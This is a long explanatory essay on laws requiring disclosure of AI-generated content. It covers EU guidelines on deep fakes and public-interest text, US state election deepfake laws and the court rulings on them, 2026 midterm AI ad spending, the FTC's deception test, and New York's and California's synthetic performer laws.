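The mayor can answer an early fake by inviting reporters to the open pool, but there is no time to do that if the fake appears the night before the vote, and nobody can rerun the election just because some voters believed it. Emergencies leave even less time, since people who see a convincing video of a burst dam may get into their cars within minutes.

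But labels can also do harm in an emergency. In several experiments they lowered belief in true claims, so "Made with AI" on an accurate flood warning might lead some residents to stay at home. A rule for emergencies needs to distinguish fake warnings from genuine ones that an official drafted with AI and checked.

Finally, the same footage may mislead viewers of a documentary, who assume that the events happened, but not viewers of a feature film, who know that the events are invented. A subject test can use this difference only if viewers can tell which kind of work they are watching.

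### What people want labelled

In the focus groups and the New York University experiment, people mostly favoured broad labelling. That doesn't show which uses they object to most.

Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, reports on a poll released in October 2026 by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants. In the poll, 95% of likely voters found it unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said, but 84% also objected to a campaign generating a voice that sounds like its own candidate. Many voters would therefore dislike the mayor's AI-voiced translation as well as the rival's fake, although only the fake misrepresents what the mayor said.

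Poll respondents judged what campaigns may do, not what campaigns should label. Someone who finds a fake speech unacceptable may object to it even with a label, and would presumably prefer a ban.

### Matters of public interest in the EU

The EU requires disclosure of AI-generated text only if it is meant to inform the public on matters of public interest, while deep fakes need a label whatever their subject. The European Commission interprets "informing the public" as conveying knowledge, opinions or facts, which excludes short texts that don't convey any of these substantially.

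Its list of public matters covers politics, public services, the courts and policing, fundamental rights, public security, public health, the environment and consumer safety. It also includes any economic, financial, scientific or cultural development that people might reasonably debate in public. Local matters count too, so an article about the local swimming pool qualifies.

The examples below come from the Commission's guidelines. Those in the middle column need a label unless a person has properly reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

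| Question | Label needed | No label needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text inform the public? | An AI summary, on a newspaper's website, of an article about a town council's decision | A fantasy novel written by AI |
| Is the subject of public interest? | A partly AI-written article comparing how diets affect a disease | A product description without claims about matters such as health, safety or sustainability |
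| Did someone publish it? | A storm warning on a weather institute's social media profile | A news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it |
| Did a person review it? | Articles that another AI system reviewed and a human editor checked only for grammar | An AI summary that a newspaper's editor-in-chief controlled |
| Does anyone answer for it? | A self-published climate book that no competent person reviewed | A research centre's peer-reviewed blog, for which the centre takes responsibility |

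The list of subjects is so broad that it excludes little journalism or commentary. It probably excludes an article about a celebrity's new haircut but could easily cover one about the celebrity's tax affairs. Whether a news publisher needs a label will depend much more often on the exemption for reviewed text than on the subject.

### What counts as human review

For this exemption to apply, the European Commission expects a reviewer with relevant knowledge and professional judgement to examine the substance of the text, which must include checking the facts. Alternatively, an editor with the power to approve, change or reject the text can exercise editorial control, which also includes checking facts and sources. Glancing at the text or correcting its spelling isn't enough, and neither is having an editorial policy that nobody applied to it.

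The exemption also depends on when the editor reviews the article. If a reporter asks AI to draft an article on the pool and an editor checks every claim before the newspaper publishes it, the article needs no label. If the newspaper then has AI rewrite the opening to attract more readers, the exemption no longer applies, because AI changed the substance after the editor approved it. The editor would have to review the new version or add a label.

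A civil protection agency can send an AI-written flood warning without a label if a public official approves it and the agency takes responsibility for it. This avoids the risk that an AI label would make residents doubt a reliable warning. A similar message sent automatically needs a label, unless the law authorises that use of AI for fighting crime.

This approach gives publishers a reason to check AI text, which arguably helps readers more than labeling an unchecked article would. It also fits the evidence that people judge an argument mainly by its reasons. But readers who want to know whether AI wrote something cannot tell from a missing label, because a person may have written the text or only checked it.

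Enforcement could be difficult too. An inspector can't tell from a finished article whether the editor spent an hour checking it or approved it unread. A newspaper with a record of corrections and approvals can more easily prove that it checked the text than a neighbourhood website with one volunteer editor can, even if both checked equally well.

Deep fakes have no similar exemption. An editor who carefully reviews a realistic AI video of the mayor still has to label it, because the scene is invented even if the script is accurate.

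### Satire and art in the EU

The disclosure duty is lighter for deep fakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works. The deployer must still disclose the use of AI, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A film-maker might put a notice in the opening credits instead of over every scene in which AI makes an actor look younger.

The word "evidently" limits this concession. To decide whether a work qualifies, the European Commission looks at its style, where it appears and what the audience expects. The ordinary disclosure duty applies if the audience could be unsure whether something is satire. It also applies when a deep fake mixes information with creative work, because the informative side takes precedence.

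Four versions of the mayor video show where the lines probably fall:

| What the video shows | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| The mayor flying over the town hall and drinking the pool through a straw | Not a deep fake, because it is physically impossible and nobody would take it for real |
| A lifelike mayor selling tickets to a puddle, in an obvious comedy sketch about budget cuts | A deep fake with the lighter duty |
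| A lifelike mayor announcing the closure at an ordinary press conference | A deep fake with the ordinary duty |
| An invented press conference in a programme that mixes jokes with local news | Probably the ordinary duty, because the informative character prevails |

A caption calling the ordinary press conference a joke might not be enough, especially if viewers could easily miss it. In the Commission's similar examples, the lighter treatment covers an altered image that places a politician in a scene clearly meant to mock a policy, but not an image that implies celebrities did something they never did, without any satirical or fictional purpose.

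These categories protect satirists from clumsy labels, but applying them requires a judgement about humour. A joke that is obvious to people who follow local politics may fool a visitor, so the Commission interprets the exception strictly.

### American state laws on campaign material

More than 30 states had passed laws on AI in political advertising by June 2026, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley. Counts vary with what people include, and Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026) put the number at 29 two months later.

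| Approach | What it means for a campaign | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Visible or audible label | It may use a deepfake if it discloses the AI | New Mexico, Mississippi |
| Label and data in the file | It must also tag the file's metadata | Colorado, Washington |
| Ban | It may not use a realistic imitation to deceive voters | Maryland, Texas |
| Right to one's likeness | The person imitated can sue, as the owner of a trademark might | Montana, Virginia |

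Labels are the most common approach. Some states combine several, and Montana also had a disclosure law for deepfakes in campaign material.

The bans apply at different times. Maryland's applies all year, while Texas's applies in the 30 days before an election. Minnesota's begins 90 days before a party's nominating convention, and applies again once absentee voting starts before a primary or general election. A short window limits the restriction to the period when a correction is least likely to arrive in time, but it also lets someone release a fake just before the window opens and leave it online.

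The states also differ on who can enforce the rules. In most, a candidate shown in a deepfake can sue whoever paid for or sponsored it. California let anyone sue, while in Maryland only the state can. Penalties range from small fines to prison.

Most states exempt satire and parody, whereas the EU still requires a discreet label on satirical deepfakes. Most states also let broadcasters show a deepfake in genuine news reporting, though they often require a warning if the broadcaster suspects the recording is not authentic. Without that exception, a station reporting on the mayor's fake speech might break the law by showing it.

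Oregon's 2024 law covers communications for or against a candidate or ballot measure. The bill includes spending "of any amount", so a volunteer's cheap video can fall under the same rule as a television campaign. Coverage depends on the political subject and the content, and there is no minimum audience.

### The Lockwood investigation

Jonathan Lockwood's campaign videos were the first test of Oregon's disclosure law. Lockwood ran in the May 2026 Republican primary for the congressional seat held by Democrat Janelle Bynum. *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (VanderHart, 2026) describes one video in which Bynum hands a drag queen the keys to a girls' locker room. Another shows Bynum and Governor Tina Kotek tormenting children. Kotek has glowing red eyes, Bynum has claws, and blood pours from the mouth of a winged goat statue. That video had more than 300,000 views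 on Facebook by July. None of the videos had an AI label.

The statute, as FlawFinder reproduces it, requires a label only if two conditions hold. A reasonable person must believe that the content depicts a real individual's appearance, speech or conduct, even though it did not occur. The content must also leave a materially different impression from the unaltered original. Lockwood denied breaking the law, told state officials that nobody could mistake the videos for reality, and cited the exemption for satire and parody.

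That defence seems strong for the goat statue. But the definition leaves some room for argument, because viewers can recognise a real politician's face without believing the scene happened. Lockwood also posted an AI-made scene of rioters attacking Trump supporters in Portland. Viewers might believe that scene more easily than the one with the claws, but the definition concerns depictions of an individual, so it could exclude a crowd of anonymous rioters.

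Lockwood lost the primary, and Axios reported that the investigation was still open on 12 August 2026. If the state takes the case to court and wins, the fine can be up to $10,000. Any penalty would come long after the vote, too late to correct the videos, so the law could have helped in this race only by deterring them.

A Colorado state hearing officer quickly dismissed a similar complaint in November 2026, according to Focal News' *Colorado Hearing Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute* (2026). The video showed a state senator, Cathy Kipp, as a grocery cashier. The officer treated it as parody and satire under Colorado's deepfake disclosure law, and Kipp cannot file the complaint again.

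### A realistic photograph

A less dramatic picture may be a better test of Oregon's law. Don't Rank Julia, a political committee opposing Julia Brim-Edwards's candidacy for chair of Multnomah County, posted a photograph that resembled a frame from a 2023 television interview, but her skin looked greyer, her smile was gone and the leaves behind her had turned brown. OPB's *Did a Multnomah County opposition campaign violate state AI disclosure law?* (2026) quotes a complaint that the picture added 15 to 20 years to her age.

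Nothing in the picture warns viewers that it is a joke or that anyone altered it. It also makes no false statement that the candidate could deny, whereas the mayor could deny closing the pool. If the complaint describes it correctly, the picture fits the law's purpose much better than claws and a bleeding statue do. But a grim expression probably does less harm than an invented speech.

The evidence that the picture was made with AI was fairly good. The file's metadata read "made with Google AI", and two online detectors classified the picture as AI-generated. But a donor to the committee said that the volunteer who designed the website had "edited in Photoshop, not AI". Both accounts could be partly true, since Photoshop has AI tools. The committee removed the picture from its website after OPB told the donor about the complaint, but left it on Instagram for at least another day.

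The Source's *Deschutes County candidate accused of illegal AI fake out on campaign website* describes another Oregon complaint, which asked the state to investigate flattering images on Brooke West's own campaign site. The complaint also asked who took the pictures, where and when they were taken, and who was in them. Those questions are sensible because an honest campaign can usually answer them more easily than it can disprove an AI detector's result.

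Political opponents brought all three Oregon complaints. Lockwood's came from a Democrat running for Congress in another district, West's from a strategist working for a rival, and the one about Brim-Edwards from a donor to Brim-Edwards's campaign. Rivals have good reason to watch for unlabelled fakes, but they also have reason to make weak accusations. The Daily Chronicle's *Oregon Democrats decried a deepfake* (2026) reports that the evidence for one widely publicised accusation in the state did not withstand scrutiny. Like a fake, a public accusation of faking can damage a campaign before anyone has checked it.

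### What failed in court

California passed two election deepfake laws in September 2024. AB 2839 restricted people who spread deceptive election material, and AB 2655 put duties on large platforms. Christopher Kohls, who had used an AI-generated voice to parody a Kamala Harris advertisement, sued the day the governor signed them. X, Rumble and the satirical site The Babylon Bee also challenged the laws.

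AB 2839 applied mainly in the 120 days before an election. It covered realistic false depictions likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, and anyone who received the material could sue. Satire was allowed only with a label in text at least as large as the largest other text in the video. Kohls pointed out that a label that size would not fit on the screen.

A federal judge suspended most of AB 2839 in October 2024. The judge accepted that deepfakes pose real risks but found that the law restricted far too much protected speech, including parody. The judge also found that the state could rely on narrower tools, such as defamation law and replies from candidates. At that stage, the judge left in place only the duty to announce that audio recordings used AI.

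In August 2025, the same court struck down both laws. It held that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment and that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. AB 2655 had required platforms with at least a million users in California to remove some deceptive election content and label other items. State legislators could fix the size of a label in a new bill, but they could not remove the conflict with federal law by rewording the label.

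Wiley's guide, *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, attributes the defeats of the California law and a similar one in Hawaii to missing exemptions for satire. That was an important defect, but California's law also failed because its standard of harm was vague and it let so many people sue. By August 2026, California legislators were trying again, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026).

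Minnesota's law has held up better so far. It bans spreading a realistic deepfake without the consent of the person depicted in order to injure a candidate or influence an election, and violating it is a crime. Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, asked a federal judge to suspend the law, but the judge refused in January 2025. Kohls made labelled parodies that the law probably didn't cover, and Franson had waited too long to claim urgency. The ruling therefore did not settle whether the law is constitutional. X filed a separate challenge that April, and Axios still listed Minnesota among the states with a ban in August 2026.

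Disclosure requirements, like bans, can be vulnerable to First Amendment challenges. In September 2026, a judge restricted enforcement of Montana's disclosure law for campaign deepfakes, according to Ambarian (2026), *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*. The judge, Susan Watters, sided on First Amendment grounds with a political action committee accused of breaking the law, according to Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. The Supreme Court has upheld many requirements to disclose who paid for a political message, but its reasoning does not automatically extend to requirements to disclose how the message was made.

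These rulings favour narrow rules. A law would be more likely to survive a court challenge if it covered realistic false footage of identifiable people, left out satire, required a notice that fits on the screen and put the duty to disclose on the campaign that paid. Even that law could fail if a court found that the state had less restrictive ways to protect voters.

### No federal rule

Congress has not set a general standard for AI in political advertisements. In July 2024 the FCC proposed a limited rule that would have required broadcasters, cable systems and satellite services to ask each buyer of a political advertisement whether it contained AI-generated content. If it did, they would have had to announce this on air and record it in their public files. The proposal covered advertisements about candidates or political issues and did not ban any use of AI.

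The proposal resembled the old sponsorship rules, and a dishonest buyer could evade either by answering "no". The proposal also would not have covered social media or most streaming services, which the FCC does not regulate as broadcasters. The same fake of a candidate could therefore have carried a notice on television but not on social media.

The FCC has not turned the proposal into a rule. In September 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) still found no federal requirement to disclose AI in political advertisements. Axios reported that House Democrats planned to introduce legislation in 2027 if they regained control.

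### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns used far more AI in the 2026 midterm elections than two years earlier. The main count comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a group of political scientists that tracks election advertising. Its researchers looked for AI disclaimers, followed news reports, and had coders flag suspicious pictures. They added spending estimates from AdImpact, an ad-tracking company.

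| Date in 2026 | AI advertisements found | Estimated spending | Without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | At least $19.7 million | – |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% of advertisements |
| 11 October | 220 | Over $137 million | About 73% of advertisements |
| 12 November | – | $187 million | – |

The first figure comes from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026). *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives the same October total as Greenwood and notes that the Wesleyan project had found less than $50,000 of such spending in 2024. The last figure comes from *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), which credits the journalism organisation Poynter without naming the tracker. Its comparison with 2024 fits Wesleyan's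 figures, so the total may come from the same project.

The more expensive advertisements were less likely to carry a label. In September, 69% of the advertisements had no label, but they accounted for 78% of the spending. Average spending was roughly $550,000 per unlabelled advertisement and $345,000 per labelled one. This could be because campaigns put more money behind advertisements they didn't have to label, or because they avoided labels on the ones they cared about most.

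The true share without disclaimers could be even higher, because AI-generated advertisements with a disclaimer are easy to find, while coders may never notice one that hides its use of AI well. News coverage probably also skews the sample towards strange or controversial advertisements that journalists want to write about. The researchers call their totals an undercount.

Missing disclaimers were not necessarily illegal. The advertisements ran in 34 states, according to Greenwood, and only about 30 states required any kind of disclaimer. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) attributes many of the omissions to the patchwork of state laws. A typical deepfake law would also not cover some uses of AI, such as generating a generic shot of two people shaking hands.

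Rogelberg reports that an advertisement by Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, showed an AI version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented speech about God and gender. The crayon suggests a joke, but the speech could still mislead voters about Talarico's views. A disclosure rule that exempts satire has to deal with satirical advertisements that could also mislead voters.

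About 81% of the advertisements counted by October came from Republican sponsors and 12% from Democratic ones. A universal disclosure rule would therefore have affected Republicans much more in this election. That does not make the rule unfair, but it gives the parties reason to view it differently. These shares could change as more Democratic campaigns adopt the technology.

### Should the law cover deception by any technique?

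Critics of AI-specific rules object that false footage harms voters however it is made. In 2019 someone slowed down a genuine video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, so that her speech sounded slurred, which didn't require AI. If a rival altered Brim-Edwards's face by hand, the picture would mislead voters just as much as an AI version. An AI-only rule would require a label on only the AI version, and could teach viewers to trust the unlabelled picture.

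It also encourages arguments about which tool was used. The volunteer's reported defence, that the photograph was edited in Photoshop, would be irrelevant under a rule that applied to any realistic false picture a campaign published of its opponent.

American campaign law already bars federal candidates from fraudulently pretending to speak for an opponent, and in September 2024 the FEC confirmed that this applies whatever technology the candidate uses. But the ban covers only impersonation by candidates and their agents, and many damaging fakes come from outside groups that do not pretend to represent the person shown.

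Article 35(1)(k) of the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers prominent markings for realistic fakes on very large platforms, is a broader example. The European Commission contrasts it with Article 50 of the AI Act because it applies to fakes made with any tool. A large platform could therefore mark the slowed-down Pelosi video, which would not need a label under the AI Act. The provision also mentions an easy way for users to flag such content themselves.

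The AI Act makes those who publish AI-generated content, such as campaigns, responsible for disclosure, while the platform provision makes platforms responsible. A campaign already knows how it made a video, but a platform often has to work this out after publication. Combining the two rules covers more fakes than either would alone, but it requires platforms to judge what really happened.

The best argument for singling out AI is that it makes deception cheaper and easier to produce in volume. Before generative AI, a convincing fake film of the mayor required an actor who looked and sounded right, a camera crew and an editor. Now one supporter can make several versions in an afternoon. *AI Is Reshaping Political Ads* (Bonn, 2026) reports that AI political advertisements have become cheaper and harder for voters to spot. PolitiFact describes a group that, over several days, posted six advertisements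 with AI content mocking Talarico.

The rise in spending from under $50,000 to $187 million shows how quickly campaigns adopted AI. The estimates are weak evidence of production costs, because they mainly measure what campaigns paid to show the advertisements. Lower production costs don't make each fake more harmful, but they allow many more people to make one, including in village elections where nobody would have paid for a film crew.

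This justifies new attention to fakes, but a law need not define them by the use of AI. Legislators could require a label on any realistic footage that falsely shows an identifiable candidate saying or doing something, and the label could state that the scene did not happen. That would treat AI and manual editing alike and give voters the information they need about the mayor's speech.

A rule limited to words and actions that never occurred would let a campaign cut a candidate's long answer down to one unfortunate sentence without labeling it. Every word would be genuine, but the result could mislead more people than an invented scene. If the law also covered misleading cuts, regulators would have to decide what the candidate really meant, and nearly every attack advertisement would be open to complaint. The narrower rule avoids most of those disputes.

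## When should advertising and paid content disclose AI use?

American law already bans deceptive commercial advertising, whatever technique the seller uses. Faking a product photograph breaks the same rule whether the seller uses Photoshop or an AI model. Lawmakers who add AI rules to this general ban can apply them to any use of AI in an advertisement, or only to uses that could change a buyer's decision.

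The first trigger is easy to apply, because the advertiser doesn't have to guess what buyers care about. South Korea has chosen it for advertising, an approach that the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body for online advertising, calls "blanket labeling" (IAB, 2026). But advertisers now use AI for product photographs, voices, music and headlines, so the label would soon appear on most advertisements and give buyers little information about any of them. The second trigger avoids this, but it needs a test of what matters to buyers, which the FTC has had for over forty years.

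### The FTC's test of deception

In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) explained that an advertisement is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. It contains a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. The agency doesn't have to show that anyone was actually fooled.
2. It would mislead a consumer who acts reasonably. If the seller targets a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the agency considers a reasonable member of that group.
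3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it.

The second condition protects sellers from far-fetched misunderstandings. A few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but a baker in Ohio can still sell it under that name. Under the third condition, the FTC presumes that some information is material, including express claims and anything that significantly involves health or safety. Depending on the facts, it also presumes that a product's central characteristics are material, such as what it does, how well it works and what it costs. For other information, it may want evidence, such as a reliable survey or a higher price for products with the advertised feature. None of the three conditions depends on how many people see the advertisement.

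The FTC does not treat every omission as deceptive, even when the missing information would help consumers. It once rejected a proposal to require nutrition facts in food advertisements because the need for them depended on what each advertisement claimed about nutrition. By the same reasoning, a seller who uses AI has to disclose it only if buyers would otherwise believe something false that matters to them.

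### Four advertisements for a mixer

Suppose the manufacturer of the $400 mixer makes four advertisements with AI.

| What AI made | Likely to mislead about something material? | Would "Made with AI" be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A farmhouse kitchen behind a photograph of the real mixer | No | No label needed |
| A picture of the mixer kneading two kilos of stiff dough, which would stall the real motor | Yes, about performance | No |
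| A customer who has "used it every day for three years" | Yes, about experience with the product | No |
| A pastry chef "with 20 years in the trade" who recommends it | Yes, about expertise | No |

A seller advertising a mixer would not need to disclose that AI generated the kitchen in the picture, since hardly anyone chooses a mixer for the kitchen around it. Disclosure would be needed if the seller were letting holiday cottages and AI had added the sea view, because people may book a cottage for its view.

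The manufacturer has to change the dough picture because it makes a false claim about the motor. Buyers wouldn't learn from an AI label how much dough the mixer can handle, and the FTC warns that fine print and routine disclaimers may not correct a misleading message.

Using an invented customer breaks a more specific rule, the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), which bans fake reviews and testimonials. NutraIngredients-USA's *FTC announces Final Rule banning fake reviews and testimonials* (2024) explains that the ban covers AI-generated reviews and testimonials from people who don't exist. The FTC has since sent warning letters to ten companies over their review practices. According to LexBlog, the letters were not findings of guilt, but penalties can reach $53,088 per violation. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) gives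 recipients five business days to describe how they will comply.

A chef's recommendation is an opinion, but it can still deceive if it misrepresents the chef's qualifications. In *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law*, Protzmann (2026) argues that an "AI-generated" label cannot fix an advertisement whose main deception is a human endorsement that never happened. Protzmann, an attorney at the self-regulatory body NAD, gives the example of a virtual influencer who says "I am human" next to a label that contradicts the claim.

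In all four cases, the label is either unnecessary or inadequate. It could be more useful in a fifth advertisement, where an AI-made presenter switches the mixer on and accurately states its price and capacity, without claiming any experience or expertise. The audience is mistaken only in thinking that the presenter is a person.

### New York's law on synthetic performers

The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2025) requires an advertisement to "conspicuously disclose" a synthetic performer, which is a digital figure meant to look like a human performer but not recognisable as any real one. The figure may be produced by generative AI or any other "software algorithm", so older kinds of computer animation can count if they look human enough. An AI copy of a famous chef does not count, although it may break other laws on false endorsement or the use of someone's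 likeness without consent.

The duty to disclose applies only to businesses that create advertisements for goods or services they deal in and have actual knowledge that the performer is synthetic. A mixer manufacturer that never asks how its agency made an advertisement may therefore have no duty to disclose. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law exempts audio advertisements, AI translation of a human performer, and advertisements for films, games and similar works that use synthetic performers in the same way as the advertisement. It also exempts newspapers, broadcasters and other media that only carry the advertisement.

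New York's disclosure law took effect on 9 June 2026. *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA was the law's biggest supporter, while the American Association of Advertising Agencies warned that it would burden brands with "compliance uncertainty". Federal policy adds to the uncertainty, because on the day New York enacted the law, the Trump administration unveiled an executive order aimed at overriding state AI rules (DWT, *New York State of Mind*, 2026).

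The agencies had a point about uncertainty in New York's synthetic performer law. In *NY “Synthetic Performer” Law Goes into Effect*, Mon (2026) asks whether one synthetic face in a background crowd triggers the duty to disclose, and the law doesn't seem to distinguish it from a leading role. Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* points out that the law doesn't define what counts as a single violation. Showing one film in 50 places could count as one violation or 50.

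Consumers can't sue under the law, so they have to complain to the state's attorney general. Net Influencer's *New York AI Disclosure Law Draws First Complaints*, citing Bloomberg Law, says that the office had begun to receive complaints by September. The article mentions no penalties or court cases.

One of the lawyers it quotes, Robert Freund, doubts that people suffer any harm "simply based on the fact that somebody appears real when they're not". This is a strong objection for the fifth mixer advertisement, since buyers would probably make the same decision if they knew. It is weaker for clothes, because fit is one of the main things a buyer wants to know about, and an AI-made model shows a dress fitting in a way it never did on a real person. Samantha Rothaus, another lawyer, thinks the danger is greatest when a whole influencer account is fictional and its followers don't realise it.

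### Hawaii and California

In July 2026, Hawaii passed a law that Kelley Drye's *Hawaii Enacts a “Synthetic Performer” Law* calls virtually identical to New York's. California's governor signed a different version on 16 September. It should apply from 1 January 2027, the usual date for California laws signed this year. The table compares California's version with New York's, using the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1050* (2026).

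| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who must disclose | Businesses that create advertisements for what they sell | Anyone who creates an advertisement and has it published |
| Appearances covered | Any | Prominent ones: demonstrating the product, delivering the message, or illustrating or reacting to it |
| Voices | Audio advertisements exempt | Covered |
| Knowledge | Actual knowledge | No such condition in the text |
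| Wording | Left to the advertiser | Similar to "no human performer is depicted" |
| Media that carry the advertisement | Exempt | Must stop showing it once served with a court order |
| Penalty | $1,000, then $5,000 | Those of existing false advertising law |

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *False advertising* (2026) analysed an early version of the law that applied to any synthetic performer. Legislators later limited the law to prominent synthetic performers, so advertisers do not have to decide whether synthetic faces in a crowd require disclosure. They also extended it to synthetic voices, which matters because a voice often delivers most of an advertisement's message.

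Neither state set a minimum audience. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) reports that, in the same session, California's SB 1000 removed the threshold of a million monthly users from the state's AI Transparency Act, so AI companies' duties under that act no longer depend on how many users their tools have.

### Advertisements under the EU guidelines

The EU's duty to label deep fakes also applies to advertisements, including those that companies outside the EU direct at viewers in the EU. The European Commission's examples are enough to classify most of the mixer advertisements.

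A real car in front of an AI background is not a deep fake as long as the picture doesn't mislead people about the car, so the farmhouse kitchen needs no label. Talking mice in a cheese advertisement don't need one either. An AI image of a product is a deep fake if it can mislead people about the product's appearance, characteristics or use, for example by making it look better than it is. The dough picture therefore needs a label, although adding one doesn't make a misleading advertisement lawful.

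Realistic invented people also count as deep fakes. Evidently creative works receive lighter treatment, but the European Commission does not extend this to a teleshopping-style video in which simulated consumers use a product to persuade viewers to buy it, or to a synthetic influencer who tests a sponsored product in a video that only shows what the product does. Advertisements can still qualify as evidently creative or fictional, depending on the case.

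The duty to disclose AI use does not cover most advertising text. An AI-written line such as "Our quietest mixer yet" needs no label, but text that makes claims about matters such as health may need one unless it qualifies for the exemption for reviewed text.

The EU's rule for images and video therefore doesn't cover all AI use, but it can apply even when the AI use doesn't affect the buyer's decision. The European Commission notes that a "false appearance" of authenticity is a separate question from deception in consumer law. The AI-generated presenter who reads out true facts about the mixer probably needs a label in the EU, as in New York, because the presenter looks like a real person.

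That makes the rule easier to apply to people than to products. Advertisers have always made products look better than they are. A food stylist who uses glycerine to make a burger look juicier needs no AI label, but a company that uses AI for the same effect may need one, and has to judge when "more appealing" becomes misleading.

### The industry's framework and the platforms' rules

The IAB's voluntary framework for advertisers, published in January 2026, asks for a visible label when AI could mislead a reasonable consumer about what is authentic, factual or human-created. It also asks advertisers to record AI involvement in the ad file's metadata. It does not cover ordinary social media posts unless a brand uses them as advertisements.

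The worked examples don't always follow the principle. A furniture retailer that uses prompts to generate pictures of its products in various rooms must label them, even if every sofa is shown accurately. A hotel that uses AI to deepen the colours of a sunset and remove tourists from footage of its property doesn't have to label the footage, because the framework treats these changes as standard editing. Yet someone looking for a quiet hotel could easily book a different one if the footage showed the tourists. Under the FTC's test, the hotel's footage is therefore a bigger problem than the retailer's pictures, although the hotel used less AI.

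The examples probably reflect what agencies can check. A production manager knows whether a picture was generated from a prompt, but would have to think about each customer to know whether missing tourists matter. The framework has an exception for edits that create a material risk of misleading people, and the hotel example would have been a good place to use it.

Under the IAB's rules, a living actor's cloned voice needs no label in a scripted product endorsement if the actor agreed to the cloning, but a dead actor's cloned voice needs one whenever it says anything new, even if the estate agrees. The rule for dead actors protects something other than buyers' decisions, since a product works equally well whoever recommends it.

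Platforms' rules only partly overlap with the IAB framework. Meta adds an "AI info" label to certain advertisements based on what the advertiser declares. TikTok's and YouTube's disclosure rules for realistic content apply whether or not the content sells anything, while Google's separate duty for advertisers covered election advertising. The IAB warns that large platforms may also add labels automatically when its framework would not require them. In one of its examples, a supplement company places photographs of real bottles in AI-made kitchens and gyms. The company could follow the framework and still find an AI label on its advertisement.

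### Why advertisers stay silent

The IAB cites survey research in which 76% of American adults wanted to know when generative AI had helped to create something. In its own study of younger consumers, 38% saw brands that advertise with AI as creative and 20% saw them as inauthentic. A label might therefore help a brand, although respondents were answering general questions, and people may react differently to a label on an advertisement they are watching.

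Experiments suggest that disclosing AI use could reduce an advertiser's sales, since people who disclosed it were trusted less, both in politics and outside it. The effect may be weaker for a product such as a mixer than for a political candidate, because buyers can return a product that disappoints them. But even a small loss in sales could exceed New York's penalties for failing to disclose.

Suppose the fifth mixer advertisement would earn $200,000 in profit without a label, and the label would reduce this by 2%, or $4,000. Suppose also that a company that omits the label has a one in ten chance of paying a penalty.

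| Penalty | Amount | Expected cost of silence | Does silence pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, one violation | $1,000 | $100 | Yes |
| One violation at the FTC's maximum for fake reviews | $53,088 | $5,309 | No |
| New York, if each of 50 placements counts separately | $246,000 | $24,600 | No |

The FTC's figure is only for comparison, because its rule covers fake reviews, not honest presenters. If an advertiser is fined for a single violation in New York, omitting the label would save money even if the state caught every offender, because the $1,000 fine is less than the $4,000 the label would cost. Whether the law deters anyone therefore depends on how a violation is defined, which the law leaves open. Embarrassment could add to the penalty, but most customers will never hear about a $1,000 fine.

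The incentive also affects which advertisements carry labels. Companies that expect to lose little by disclosing AI use will comply, while those whose sales depend most on viewers believing in the presenter have the most to gain from not disclosing it. Honest companies could avoid both the label and the risk by hiring an actor, as SAG-AFTRA would like.

### Compelled disclosure in commercial speech

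American courts give states more room to require disclosures from sellers than from political speakers. The leading case is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they could still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to mention those costs. A state can require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of a service if the requirement reasonably relates to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

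The Court reasoned that commercial speech deserves protection mainly because it informs consumers, so a seller has little constitutional interest in withholding a fact. Courts want much stronger reasons before they let a government require additions to political speech, which deserves protection for its own sake. Sellers also usually know the facts about their products, and the prospect of profit makes them less likely than a leafleter to stop speaking because of a small disclosure requirement.

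*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited the disclosures that states can require. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which oppose abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. The Supreme Court held that *Zauderer* didn't apply, because the notice concerned the state's services instead of the centres' own, and because abortion is a controversial topic. California had also required unlicensed centres to say in their advertisements that they were unlicensed. The Court found this unduly burdensome, since a two-word "Choose Life" billboard would have needed a 29-word notice in as many as 13 languages, and found that California had shown only a hypothetical harm.

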